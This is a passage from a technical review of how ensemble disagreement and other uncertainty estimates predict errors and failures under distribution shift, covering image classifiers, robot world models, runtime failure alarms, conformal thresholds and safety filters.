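Image classifiers allow much larger comparisons than robots, because measuring their accuracy requires only labelled pictures. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice with different random seeds and counted how often the two copies labelled new images differently. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on 0% to 20% of them. On standard collections of small photographs and house numbers, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When both copies were trained on the same data, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

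The networks varied in settings such as width, depth and batch size. Across all of them, R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) and Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, were generally above 0.85. Some networks had trained only on the original images, and others had also trained on altered copies. Within each group, R² was only around 0.7 and tau around 0.6, so part of the correlation across all the networks came from the difference between the two groups.

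Jiang and colleagues also proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate on average if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each label is correct. For example, suppose 90% of the possible networks label each image in a group as a cat and 10% label it as a dog. Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these images are cats and 10% are dogs. The chance that an image is a cat and a random network labels it a dog is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance of the opposite mistake is also 9%, so the error rate is 18%.

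Now suppose that under a shift only 60% of these images are cats, while the networks vote as before. Disagreement stays at 18%, but the probability that a randomly chosen network is wrong more than doubles, to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%.

Whether disagreement matches error under shift therefore has to be tested. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object) and tested them on the other three. For networks first trained on a large collection of photographs, disagreement approximately matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

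Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the theorem has little practical use. The gap between error and disagreement is at most the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring calibration error on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the reply. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on familiar data, which undermines the assumption that calibration stays the same on new data. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an operator would most want to interpret it.

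Kirsch and Gal also show that the disagreement rate in the theorem is the ensemble's prediction of its own error. This rate combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the theorem also holds for a single network that outputs probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is usually low on familiar images, so a close match between disagreement and error on those images mostly concerns aleatoric uncertainty and is weak support for a claim about epistemic uncertainty.

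The equality also counts against a steep relationship between disagreement and error, at least for single predictions. If disagreement equals error, a rise in disagreement from 5% to 6% means the same rise in error. A large loss after a small rise in disagreement would have to come from lost calibration, as in the cat example, or from a policy's errors adding up over an episode.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a relation that doesn't require calibration. They compared at least 150 networks on most shifts, including fog and snow effects and satellite images from new places and times. For each network, they plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on familiar ones, and for each pair of networks, they did the same with the rate of agreement. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative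 curve. Where the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements lay on nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

An engineer can estimate a and b from agreement, without labels for the shifted images, and then use them to predict a network's accuracy under the shift from its accuracy on familiar images. For the fog images, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, so a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images should reach about 88.3% in fog. The line through the actual accuracies, with a = 0.834 and b = −0.228, gives 87.4%.

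Accuracy on familiar data also predicts accuracy on shifted data without any uncertainty score. On the six shifts where the line fitted well, it explained 97% to 99.9% of the variation in shifted accuracy between networks on the rescaled axes. Any uncertainty score that tended to be lower for better networks would therefore correlate strongly with shifted accuracy, even if the score had nothing to do with the shift. A correlation of 0.90 across algorithms is weak validation if familiar performance alone would give 0.99.

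The linear relationship doesn't always hold. Accuracy on familiar data explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy under shift for tissue images from different hospitals, and 74% for animal photographs from automatic cameras. Agreement between models was also scattered in both cases, so an engineer could have seen without labels that the method was unreliable there.

| Type of shift | Average error of the line method (percentage points) | Average error when disagreement is used directly (percentage points) |
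|---|---|---|
| Eight shifts with a clear line | 0.3 to 3.9 | 2.6 to 9.0 |
| Tissue images | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Animal photographs | 5.0 | 7.4 |

Baek and colleagues don't claim that the phenomenon is universal, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither accuracy nor agreement falls on a line under every kind of shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the approach to large pre-trained models.

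The method needs several networks, but they can all come from one training run. Baek and colleagues saved copies of a network during training and used the agreement between them. Their estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on one shift and 3.6 on another. A robotics team with a single policy could do the same, but the result for image labels may not carry over to success rates, because two policies can grasp a mug differently and both succeed.

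Even where it works, the method predicts a network's average accuracy on a collection of images and doesn't identify which images the network will get wrong.

### The best uncertainty measure depends on the evaluation

A correlation also validates an uncertainty estimate only for a particular use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared uncertainty measures on three common tests: selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is unsure; out-of-distribution detection, where it must recognise unfamiliar inputs; and active learning, where it picks the examples a person should label next.

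The best measure depended on the task. For selective prediction, it was total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together, computed with the same loss function that scored the answers. For detecting unfamiliar images, it was mutual information. For active learning, it was a measure of whether the ensemble's members prefer the same label, regardless of how confident they are. This label-based measure did worst at detecting unfamiliar images. With an ensemble trained on everyday photographs and tested on house numbers, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.872 for mutual information. Both results came from the same networks, using different formulas to summarise their disagreement.

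*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that is closer to what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean. The test uses regret, which is a model's expected error minus the error of the best possible prediction. Measuring regret requires knowing how ambiguous each image is, so the paper uses datasets with many human labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. It ranks fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each identifies images with high regret and compares this ranking with those from other tests.

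| Ranking compared with the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, different random seed | 0.93 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Detecting images of similar but new classes | 0.18 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 |
| Active learning | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.93 between seeds shows that training noise alone does not explain the low values. But fourteen methods are a small sample. By Fisher's method, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.65, which excludes close agreement but not moderate agreement. On the other datasets, the median correlation between the regret and detection rankings was 0.21 for a group of specialised image collections, such as plankton and microscope images, and the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47 for estimating age from faces.

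Selective prediction is the closest of these tests to stopping a robot, since both involve refusing to act when failure is likely. However, its close match with the regret ranking isn't guaranteed. Paplhám and colleagues attribute the match to data in which the images with the highest total error are mostly those with the highest regret. On one collection of tree images, where ambiguity caused most of the error, the correlation fell to 0.25 for networks trained on the full spread of human labels. A robotics team therefore can't assume that the estimator that best detects unfamiliar images will also be the best at predicting failed grasps.

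Agreement on success rates may also not extend to a more detailed outcome, such as how policies fail. Some engineers test policies inside a world model to save time on the real robot, and they validate the model by checking that policies with higher success rates in reality also have higher success rates in the model. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies also fail in the same way inside the model. It ran five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 episodes per policy and task, and repeated the episodes inside seven world models. For each task, it correlated the five policies' results in the simulator with their results in each world model, then averaged the correlations over tasks.

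| What the correlation compares | Best world model (DW05) | Simulator run a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Rates of planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object | 0.456 | – |
| Rates of execution failures, such as dropping the right one | 0.348 | – |
| Rates of failure at each stage of the task | 0.052 | 0.903 |

DW05 had the highest correlation for success rates but almost none for the stage at which policies failed. The repeated simulator runs agreed closely on both, so chance differences between episodes don't explain the gap. For the other six world models, even the correlation for success rates was between −0.31 and 0.26.

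Three of the five policies were the same robot model, π0.5, trained on 100%, 50% and 20% of the task data. So the comparison has fewer than five independent policies, and averaging over 20 tasks doesn't add any. The world model could mainly be separating well-trained policies from poorly trained ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found 60 small scene changes that each shifted a policy's success rate in the simulator by at least 30 points, and they remeasured these shifts with new random seeds. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a fall of only 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Across all scene changes and models, 95.2% of the predicted shifts were too small.

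That percentage partly reflects how the pairs were chosen, because even a model that guessed at random would tend to understate changes selected for being large. Still, the results show that small changes can cause abrupt losses, and that a world model can rank policies moderately well by success rate yet miss these losses almost entirely. An uncertainty estimate that researchers have validated only with average success rates might miss them too.

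### A proposed standard of evidence

There is no agreed threshold for how much correlation is enough, and a single number couldn't suit every use, because choosing an algorithm requires different evidence from deciding when to stop a robot. The following grades are a proposal.

| Grade | Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | Uncertainty and loss put at least five algorithms or shift strengths in nearly the same order | Running a more careful test |
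| Supportive | Across independently built algorithms, the 95% interval for the correlation stays above 0.7, and uncertainty adds to what familiar performance already predicts | Choosing between algorithms under the tested shifts |
| Strong | For one policy at a fixed shift strength, uncertainty predicts which episodes fail in new scenes, and the evaluators have measured the slope | Trying an alarm while a person watches |
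| Sufficient for use | With the exact policy, estimator and a threshold fixed in advance, missed failures and false alarms both stay within the operator's limits | Relying on the alarm for the tested shifts |

Suggestive evidence requires at least five algorithms because four have too few possible orderings for even a perfect ranking to be convincing. The 0.7 threshold for supportive evidence is a convention. At a correlation of 0.7, a linear fit on uncertainty explains about half of the variation in loss. If the observed correlation is 0.90, it takes 14 independent algorithms for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 0.7, and variants of one design should count as one algorithm.

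Strong evidence requires enough failures as well as enough episodes. With 50 failures and 50 successes at one shift strength, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.85, entirely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 5 failures and 95 successes, the interval would be much wider. Evaluators should therefore choose shift strengths at which the policy fails fairly often but not always. They should also repeat the test for each kind of shift they expect.

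The highest grade adds a threshold and limits on errors because an estimate can rank episodes correctly even if its values are on the wrong scale. The grade also has to apply to the exact policy in use, so engineers would need to repeat the test after retraining.

A team with one robot can seek the higher grades of evidence without first obtaining supportive evidence. If uncertainty reliably predicts the failures of the robot's policy, the team doesn't need the relation to hold across other algorithms for that robot. Correlation across algorithms matters for the general claim about trained policies, which also requires similar within-policy results and slopes for many independent algorithms.

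Some engineers may find this too strict, since robot episodes are slow and few laboratories can build 14 independent algorithms. Weaker evidence can be enough when a mistake does little harm. If a false alarm just stops the arm and takes up a few seconds of somebody's time, a team could reasonably try the alarm on suggestive evidence. It shouldn't remove a guard rail or a human supervisor on the same evidence, because an undetected failure could then injure someone.

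## Turning a rise into an expected loss and an alarm threshold

Uncertainty estimates can rank cases correctly and still be badly wrong about the size of the errors. Suppose a robot arm's grasp predictions for three mug positions are off by 1, 4 and 20 cm. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 cm would have a rank correlation of 1 with the errors, and so would estimates of 5, 50 and 500 cm. An engineer could use either set to identify the riskiest position, but not to tell whether the gripper will close within 1 cm of the mug.

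An alarm can work with an uncertainty estimate that only ranks cases by error, because engineers can choose the threshold from recorded episodes without knowing what the estimate's units mean. To judge whether small rises reliably predict large losses, engineers also have to know how much error a given rise corresponds to, and whether that relationship holds in other conditions.

### The Robotic World Model's uncertainty

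In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a world model on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and then trained a walking policy inside it. The model reads the last 32 observations, which arrive 50 times a second, and predicts the next one. It then treats that prediction as an observation and predicts the one after it. A single recurrent network keeps a running memory of the sequence. Five small output networks, or heads, each make a prediction from that memory, and the spread of the five predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

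Li and colleagues plotted this estimate alongside the model's error as the forecast ran further ahead, and reported that it "closely follows the trend of the prediction error". On that basis they subtracted the estimate, u, from the reward r during policy training:

r̃ = r − λu

With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but in tests outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked, and a policy trained only on recorded data also walked on the physical robot.

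Tuning λ can hide an error in the scale of u. If u were ten times too small everywhere, a λ ten times larger would give the same penalty as a correctly scaled u. But no single λ could correct u if the size of the error varied between situations.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the order and the size of the estimate separately. Singh used the trained model that Li and colleagues released, and also rebuilt it and checked that the rebuilt model's outputs and gradients matched the original's exactly. The test data were the ten 20-second episodes in the release, which contain 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

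Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Some of that correlation could arise because forecasts get worse further ahead, so Singh compared the spread with the step number, which requires no ensemble. The spread ranked errors better than the step number at every forecast length from 8 steps upwards. It also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement in a test on 70 shorter stretches, but the planned test of that comparison on whole 368-step forecasts was inconclusive.

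Singh measured the size with coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted interval. If errors are normally distributed and the standard deviation σ is right, 68% of true values lie within one σ of the prediction. If σ is half what it should be, 38% do, and if it is a tenth, 8% do.

| Forecast length | True values within one σ | Factor on σ that restores 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 16% | 6.6 |
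| 100 steps (2 seconds) | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 steps (7.4 seconds) | – | 42 |

The changing factor matters more for the claim about small rises than the low coverage does. Suppose the spread rises 20%, from 0.010 for a one-step forecast to 0.012 for a 100-step forecast. With the factors in the table, the margin that covers 68% of errors grows more than fivefold, from 0.066 to 0.37. A plot of error against spread would show a large rise in error for a small rise in uncertainty, because the uncertainty estimate failed to grow with the error. A better estimate for the same model might also grow fivefold.

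### Why the spread was too small

Part of the shortfall was already present at the first step, before any error could accumulate. An ensemble's spread leaves out errors that all its members share. Each member here shares about 89% of its parameters with the other four, because all five are heads on the same recurrent network, or trunk. The heads can differ in how they read the trunk's memory, but they all lack any information the trunk failed to store.

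To test the effect of the shared trunk, Singh trained ensembles of fully separate networks. On 20 stretches from held-out episodes, these reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. But an ensemble of five separate networks also has 3.5 times as many parameters as one with a shared trunk. When Singh matched capacity, the comparison was too small to confirm a gain, so it is uncertain how much the shared trunk contributes to the gap between error and spread.

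Another reason the factor grows with forecast length is that the released code averages the five heads' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all five as the next input. Suppose the heads predict that the robot moves forward by 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 mm per step, and it actually moves 10.3 mm. After one step, the average is wrong by 0.3 mm and σ is 0.14 mm. After 100 steps, the average is wrong by 30 mm, but σ is still 0.14 mm, because every head made its latest prediction from the same averaged position.

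If each head continued from its own predictions instead, the five would end up at 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 mm, and σ would be 14 mm. The spread would grow, but the error would still be about twice σ, as it was after the first step.

When Singh ran the released model this way, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The change closed about three quarters of the gap between error and spread on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to reducing a 16-fold shortfall to a twofold one. Li and colleagues describe the uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons" in a later version of their paper, but Singh's result contradicts that for forecasts that use the average.

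The reward penalty may still work. Singh interprets the penalty as covering the error of one step at a time, as in the *MOPO* bound, so the growing gap over long forecasts is a separate problem. Singh also did not test the procedure that the released code uses to train a policy, which passes forward a single ensemble member's prediction for each simulated robot.

Singh found a different fault in the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Each head predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and Li and colleagues took the low values of σ as a sign that the environment had little randomness. In the released code, however, training draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The expected penalty is

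(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, the predicted σ came out 22 times too small. The policy never uses this number, but an engineer who read it as evidence of a predictable world would be mistaken.

### What rescaling restores

Singh corrected σ by multiplying it by a factor fitted separately for each forecast length. A single factor can't work for all lengths, because the factor required for the model is 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, one-σ coverage for the released model came within ten percentage points of 68% at every length.

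Coverage at two σ did not recover. At 100 steps it was 84%, whereas a normal distribution would give 95%. Extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution, so about three times as many errors fell outside the two σ interval as should have. This is a problem for a warning signal because the extreme errors are probably the ones that make a robot fall.

Singh trained new models and tested them on episodes not used in training. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right. But coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 separate checks, each of one factor on one held-out stretch at one forecast length.

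These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and one small dataset. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so its training data may have included the ten test episodes. Singh also didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how much the wrong scale reduces walking performance, if at all.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six uncertainty penalties on simulated robots and reported each penalty's rank and Pearson correlations with the world model's true error. On data from policies the model had not trained on, the ensemble standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a Pearson correlation of 0.56 for a one-legged hopper, and 0.82 and 0.64 for a running cheetah. It therefore ranked the errors better than it tracked them linearly. Adding more networks to an ensemble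 sometimes improved the rank correlation but worsened the Pearson correlation.

Lu and colleagues then let an automatic search choose the penalty and its settings for each task. The ensemble variance never led to good policies in the hopper tasks but brought large gains in the cheetah tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that the variance differs from the standard deviation only in the shape of its distribution. Both measures put every case in the same order, and the search could adjust λ for either, so the size of the estimate can affect a policy even when the order is fixed. Neither type of correlation would reveal a constant factor such as 6.6, but Singh's coverage measurements do.

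### From an estimate to an expected loss

To find the expected loss, an engineer can measure the success rate directly at different values of ρ, the rise relative to the in-distribution range. Even a perfectly scaled prediction error would still have to be converted into a loss of performance. In the invented graded test of the mug arm, success fell from 90% to 84%, an expected loss of 6 percentage points, at ρ = 1.1 with estimator A and ρ = 6 with estimator B. It fell to 50%, an expected loss of 40 points, at ρ = 1.4 with A and ρ = 11 with B.

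Once the engineer has such a curve, the estimator's scale doesn't matter. Suppose stopping the arm loses one minute, a failure loses four, and stopping always prevents the failure. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 25%. With straight lines drawn between the measured points, the chance reaches 25% at ρ ≈ 1.18 for estimator A and ρ ≈ 7.3 for estimator B. Both alarms would go off at about the same mug position.

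Each policy, estimator and kind of shift still needs its own curve. To measure one, the team has to let the robot fail many times, which may be too dangerous or expensive.

### Setting a threshold from successful episodes

A team without failure data can still control false alarms by using conformal prediction, which turns the ranks of past scores into a limit on the error rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. The procedure for the mug arm would be:

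1. Fix the policy, the estimator and the way of scoring an episode, such as its highest ρ before the gripper reaches the mug.
2. Record n successful episodes under familiar conditions, none of which the policy or estimator trained on.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new episode's score exceeds the threshold.

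With 19 episodes and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of being the highest. With only 18 episodes, k would still be 19, so no recorded score could serve as the threshold.

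The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the team might have recorded. A set that happens to contain no high scores would give a threshold that is too low. The chance that all 19 scores fall below the true 90th percentile is 13.5% (0.9^19), and in that case more than 10% of later successes would set off the alarm. With 99 episodes and the 95th smallest score as the threshold, the chance of exceeding that 10% rate drops to about 2.5%.

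None of this limits the number of missed failures, because the team recorded only successes and the procedure therefore uses no information about how failures score. If the arm fails because somebody turned the handle in a way the network never learned, the uncertainty score may be no different from that of an ordinary scene. The alarm would then catch about 5% of such failures, the same rate at which it flags successes.

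A shift also undermines the limit on false alarms, which depends on new successes resembling the recorded ones. A recoloured mug may raise ρ above the threshold in every episode even though the arm still succeeds. Lowering α would raise the threshold, which would reduce those alarms but also miss more real failures.

### Alarms in tests

FIPER, the alarm in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is meant to avoid stopping the robot when a situation is new but harmless, so it requires two signals at once. The first is how unfamiliar recent observations are, measured by random network distillation on the policy's embeddings. The second is the entropy of a batch of action plans sampled from the policy, which is high when the plans are scattered and low when they cluster around a few choices. FIPER sums each signal over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both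 sums exceed their thresholds.

The thresholds came from 50 successful episodes for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The tests then changed features such as block sizes, target positions and the shape of a rope. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with alarm time given as a fraction of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Time of alarm |
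|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate quantile at each time | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signals | Conformal band over the episode | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signals | One conformal value | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either signal | One conformal value | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either signal | Separate quantile at each time | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The paper's main result, in the top row, is a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Across tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. The unfamiliarity signal alone reached 0.67 and the entropy signal alone 0.74, so combining them helped.

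The paper also proves a limit on false alarms, but the proof doesn't cover the threshold in the top row. That threshold uses a separate quantile at each moment, so a successful episode has many chances to exceed it, and 35% did, although the nominal rates were between 1% and 10%. The two conformal thresholds also had false-alarm rates above the nominal ones, at 16% and 13%, probably in part because the tests included successes in unfamiliar conditions. By the ranking argument above, ten real episodes can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or 9%, so they are too few for the lower nominal rates.

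FIPER shows that an alarm can catch most failures well before an episode ends. It is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because scattered action plans can also reflect demonstrators who did the task differently. Like the alarm test by Römer and colleagues, it doesn't show how large the rises were.

A safety filter applies the threshold before the robot acts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one called UNISafe. A world model predicts the outcome of a proposed action, and an ensemble estimates the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. UNISafe treats any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold as a failure. It then computes the set of states from which the robot can still avoid both known failures and highly uncertain predictions, and overrides the policy when the proposed action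 would leave that set.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with the conformal rule above, scoring each recorded episode by a high quantile of its uncertainty values. They state that the guarantee applies only to familiar data. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither before time ran out | Policy overridden |
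|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures from 41% to 20%, but it had to override the policy over a third of the time. The version with total ensemble variance failed slightly less often but was so cautious that 28% of attempts never finished.

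Seo and colleagues also varied the threshold in a test where a simulated car had to stay out of regions its training data never entered. At the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased recognition of safe states to 98% but cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 85% for safe states and 96% for unsafe ones. An engineer who set the threshold by eye could lose half the protection without noticing, because the car would seem to run more smoothly. The test favoured uncertainty estimates, since every unsafe region was unfamiliar to the model.

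Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, fitted the threshold to measured losses instead. A policy controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated local power grid, and a slower conventional optimiser takes over when the epistemic uncertainty of the policy's predicted return is too high. Zhang compared the policy with a reference policy in unusual conditions, such as surges in demand, and kept the states in which the first policy earned much less reward or broke the grid's limits much more. The threshold is a low quantile of the uncertainty in those states. At the 10% quantile, for example, 90% of them trigger a handover.

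This limits missed failures, whereas the conformal rule limits false alarms, but it does so only for losses like those in the calibration set. With the 10% quantile, the optimiser took over from the policy in 75.8% of new episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess violations of grid limits. With the 20% quantile, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. If a handover removes all of an episode's excess violations, handing over the same number of episodes at random would remove about 76% and 62% of the total, so the uncertainty estimate added 18 and 26 percentage points. The estimate therefore helped, but the optimiser had to take over in most episodes with either quantile.

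Zhang also found that uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with excess violations. Four standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, recognised unusual conditions almost as well as the uncertainty estimate did, but their rank correlations with lost reward were between −0.22 and −0.16. As with the image classifiers, methods that detected unusual conditions well did not necessarily predict losses well.

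Zhang had to calibrate each ensemble separately because uncertainty values differed so much in scale between separately trained ensembles. A team would therefore have to reset the alarm threshold after retraining.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the policy fails, as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and also goes off in 10% of successful episodes. If 50 of 1,000 episodes would fail, it flags 45 of them and 95 of the 950 successes, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are correct. If a shift raises the number of failures to 300, 270 of the same detector's 340 alarms (79%) are correct.

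In general, for a failure rate f, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a,

share of alarms that are right = d·f / [d·f + a·(1 − f)]

The table applies this to the example and to two of FIPER's settings.

| Alarm | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms right at 50 failures per 1,000 | Alarms right at 300 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| FIPER, separate quantile at each time | 91% | 35% | 12% | 53% |
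| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 19% | 66% |

The calculation assumes that the shift changes how often the policy fails but not the two rates. In practice, harmless novelty would probably also raise the false-alarm rate.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on how much time stops and failures take. If a stop takes one minute and a failure four, as before, the example alarm uses 140 minutes on stops and saves 180 minutes of failures. FIPER with a separate quantile at each time would use about 378 minutes to save 182, so an operator would do better without it. At 300 failures, both alarms would save much more time than they used. A threshold that is too low on an ordinary day can therefore be reasonable after somebody has rearranged the workshop and failures have become more common.

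Operators rarely know the failure rate after a shift, and stopping the arm when an alarm sounds makes that rate harder to measure, because nobody sees how the episode would have ended. In tasks where a failure does no harm, a team could let the arm continue after a random sample of alarms and use the outcomes to reset the threshold.

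## When the estimate misleads

A threshold can't catch a failure that leaves the uncertainty estimate unchanged. If all five networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, or a policy competently pursues the wrong goal, ρ (the rise relative to the in-distribution range) stays low while success falls, and lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms. Estimates can also rise when no failure is coming. An engineer needs to find out what caused an alarm to misfire, because different causes have different remedies.

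### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 3.0, and five networks predict 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. Their mean is 1.00 and their standard deviation is 0.07. Someone using the standard deviation to estimate the error would expect about 0.07, but the mean is off by 2.0, 28 times as much.

For members f₁, …, f_M with mean μ and a true value y,

(1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − y)² = (μ − y)² + (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − μ)²

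The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side is the squared error of their mean prediction plus the ensemble variance. When the ensemble is large, the squared error of the mean approximates the squared bias of the training method. In the example, the squared error of the mean is 4 and the variance is 0.005, for a total of 4.005. Disagreement measures only the variance, which is about 0.1% of the total.

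Members share errors because they usually share training data and an architecture, and sometimes part of the network itself, like the trunk in the walking robot's world model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this does to disagreement. They write about language models that grade answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble whose members' errors average zero over the cases considered and have the same variance σ². If the average correlation between two members' errors is c, then for J members

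variance of the mean's error = σ² [1 + (J − 1)c] / J

expected disagreement = σ² (J − 1)(1 − c) / J

The two quantities always sum to σ², so any decrease in disagreement increases the error of the mean by the same amount. The table applies the formulas to five members with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between members' errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
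| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The third of these ensembles has a tenth of the first's uncertainty but 4.6 times its error variance, the reverse of what we would expect if the claim were true. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 5 members to 50 reduces the variance of the mean's error only from 0.92 to 0.90.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can find a shared error by studying the members' outputs alone. Adding an amount h to the true value and subtracting h from every member's error leaves the predictions unchanged. Five predictions near 1.0 look the same whether the truth is 1.0 or 3.0, so detecting the error takes an outside measurement or further assumptions. But independent noise in a single measurement looks exactly like an error that all members share. Two measurements with unrelated errors avoid this problem, because the noise drops out of the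 covariance between the errors computed from each. For the mug arm, an overhead camera and a touch sensor might work.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error real models share. Six language models simulated survey respondents in 12 countries on 60 questions, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real respondents. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, with a 95% interval of 53% to 65%.

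Disagreement still helped predict invalid estimates, which Zerhoudi defined as those wrong by more than 10 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. The AUROC was 0.71 for estimates of the share of people in one country who chose an answer, and 0.87 for estimates of the difference in that share between two countries. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled in the differences. For example, if all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, the estimated gap between the countries is still correct even though both national figures are wrong.

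The AUROC of 0.87 somewhat overstates how well disagreement predicts invalid estimates, because random variation in the simulated answers affected both the disagreement and the decision about which estimates counted as invalid. When Zerhoudi based that decision only on the sampling error of the human surveys, the AUROCs fell to 0.78 for differences and 0.63 for single countries. If researchers sent the 20% of differences with the most disagreement to human respondents, the invalid share among the rest would still be 54.8%, down from 63.7%. These shares exclude the roughly half of cases where the data were inconclusive.

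To correct the estimates, Zerhoudi calculated the constant part of the error from seven countries and subtracted it in the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. It didn't change the disagreement between models, because subtracting the same number from every model's estimate leaves the spread the same. Offsets taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points. The correction therefore requires some cases with known answers, and it works when the error in those cases carries over to new ones.

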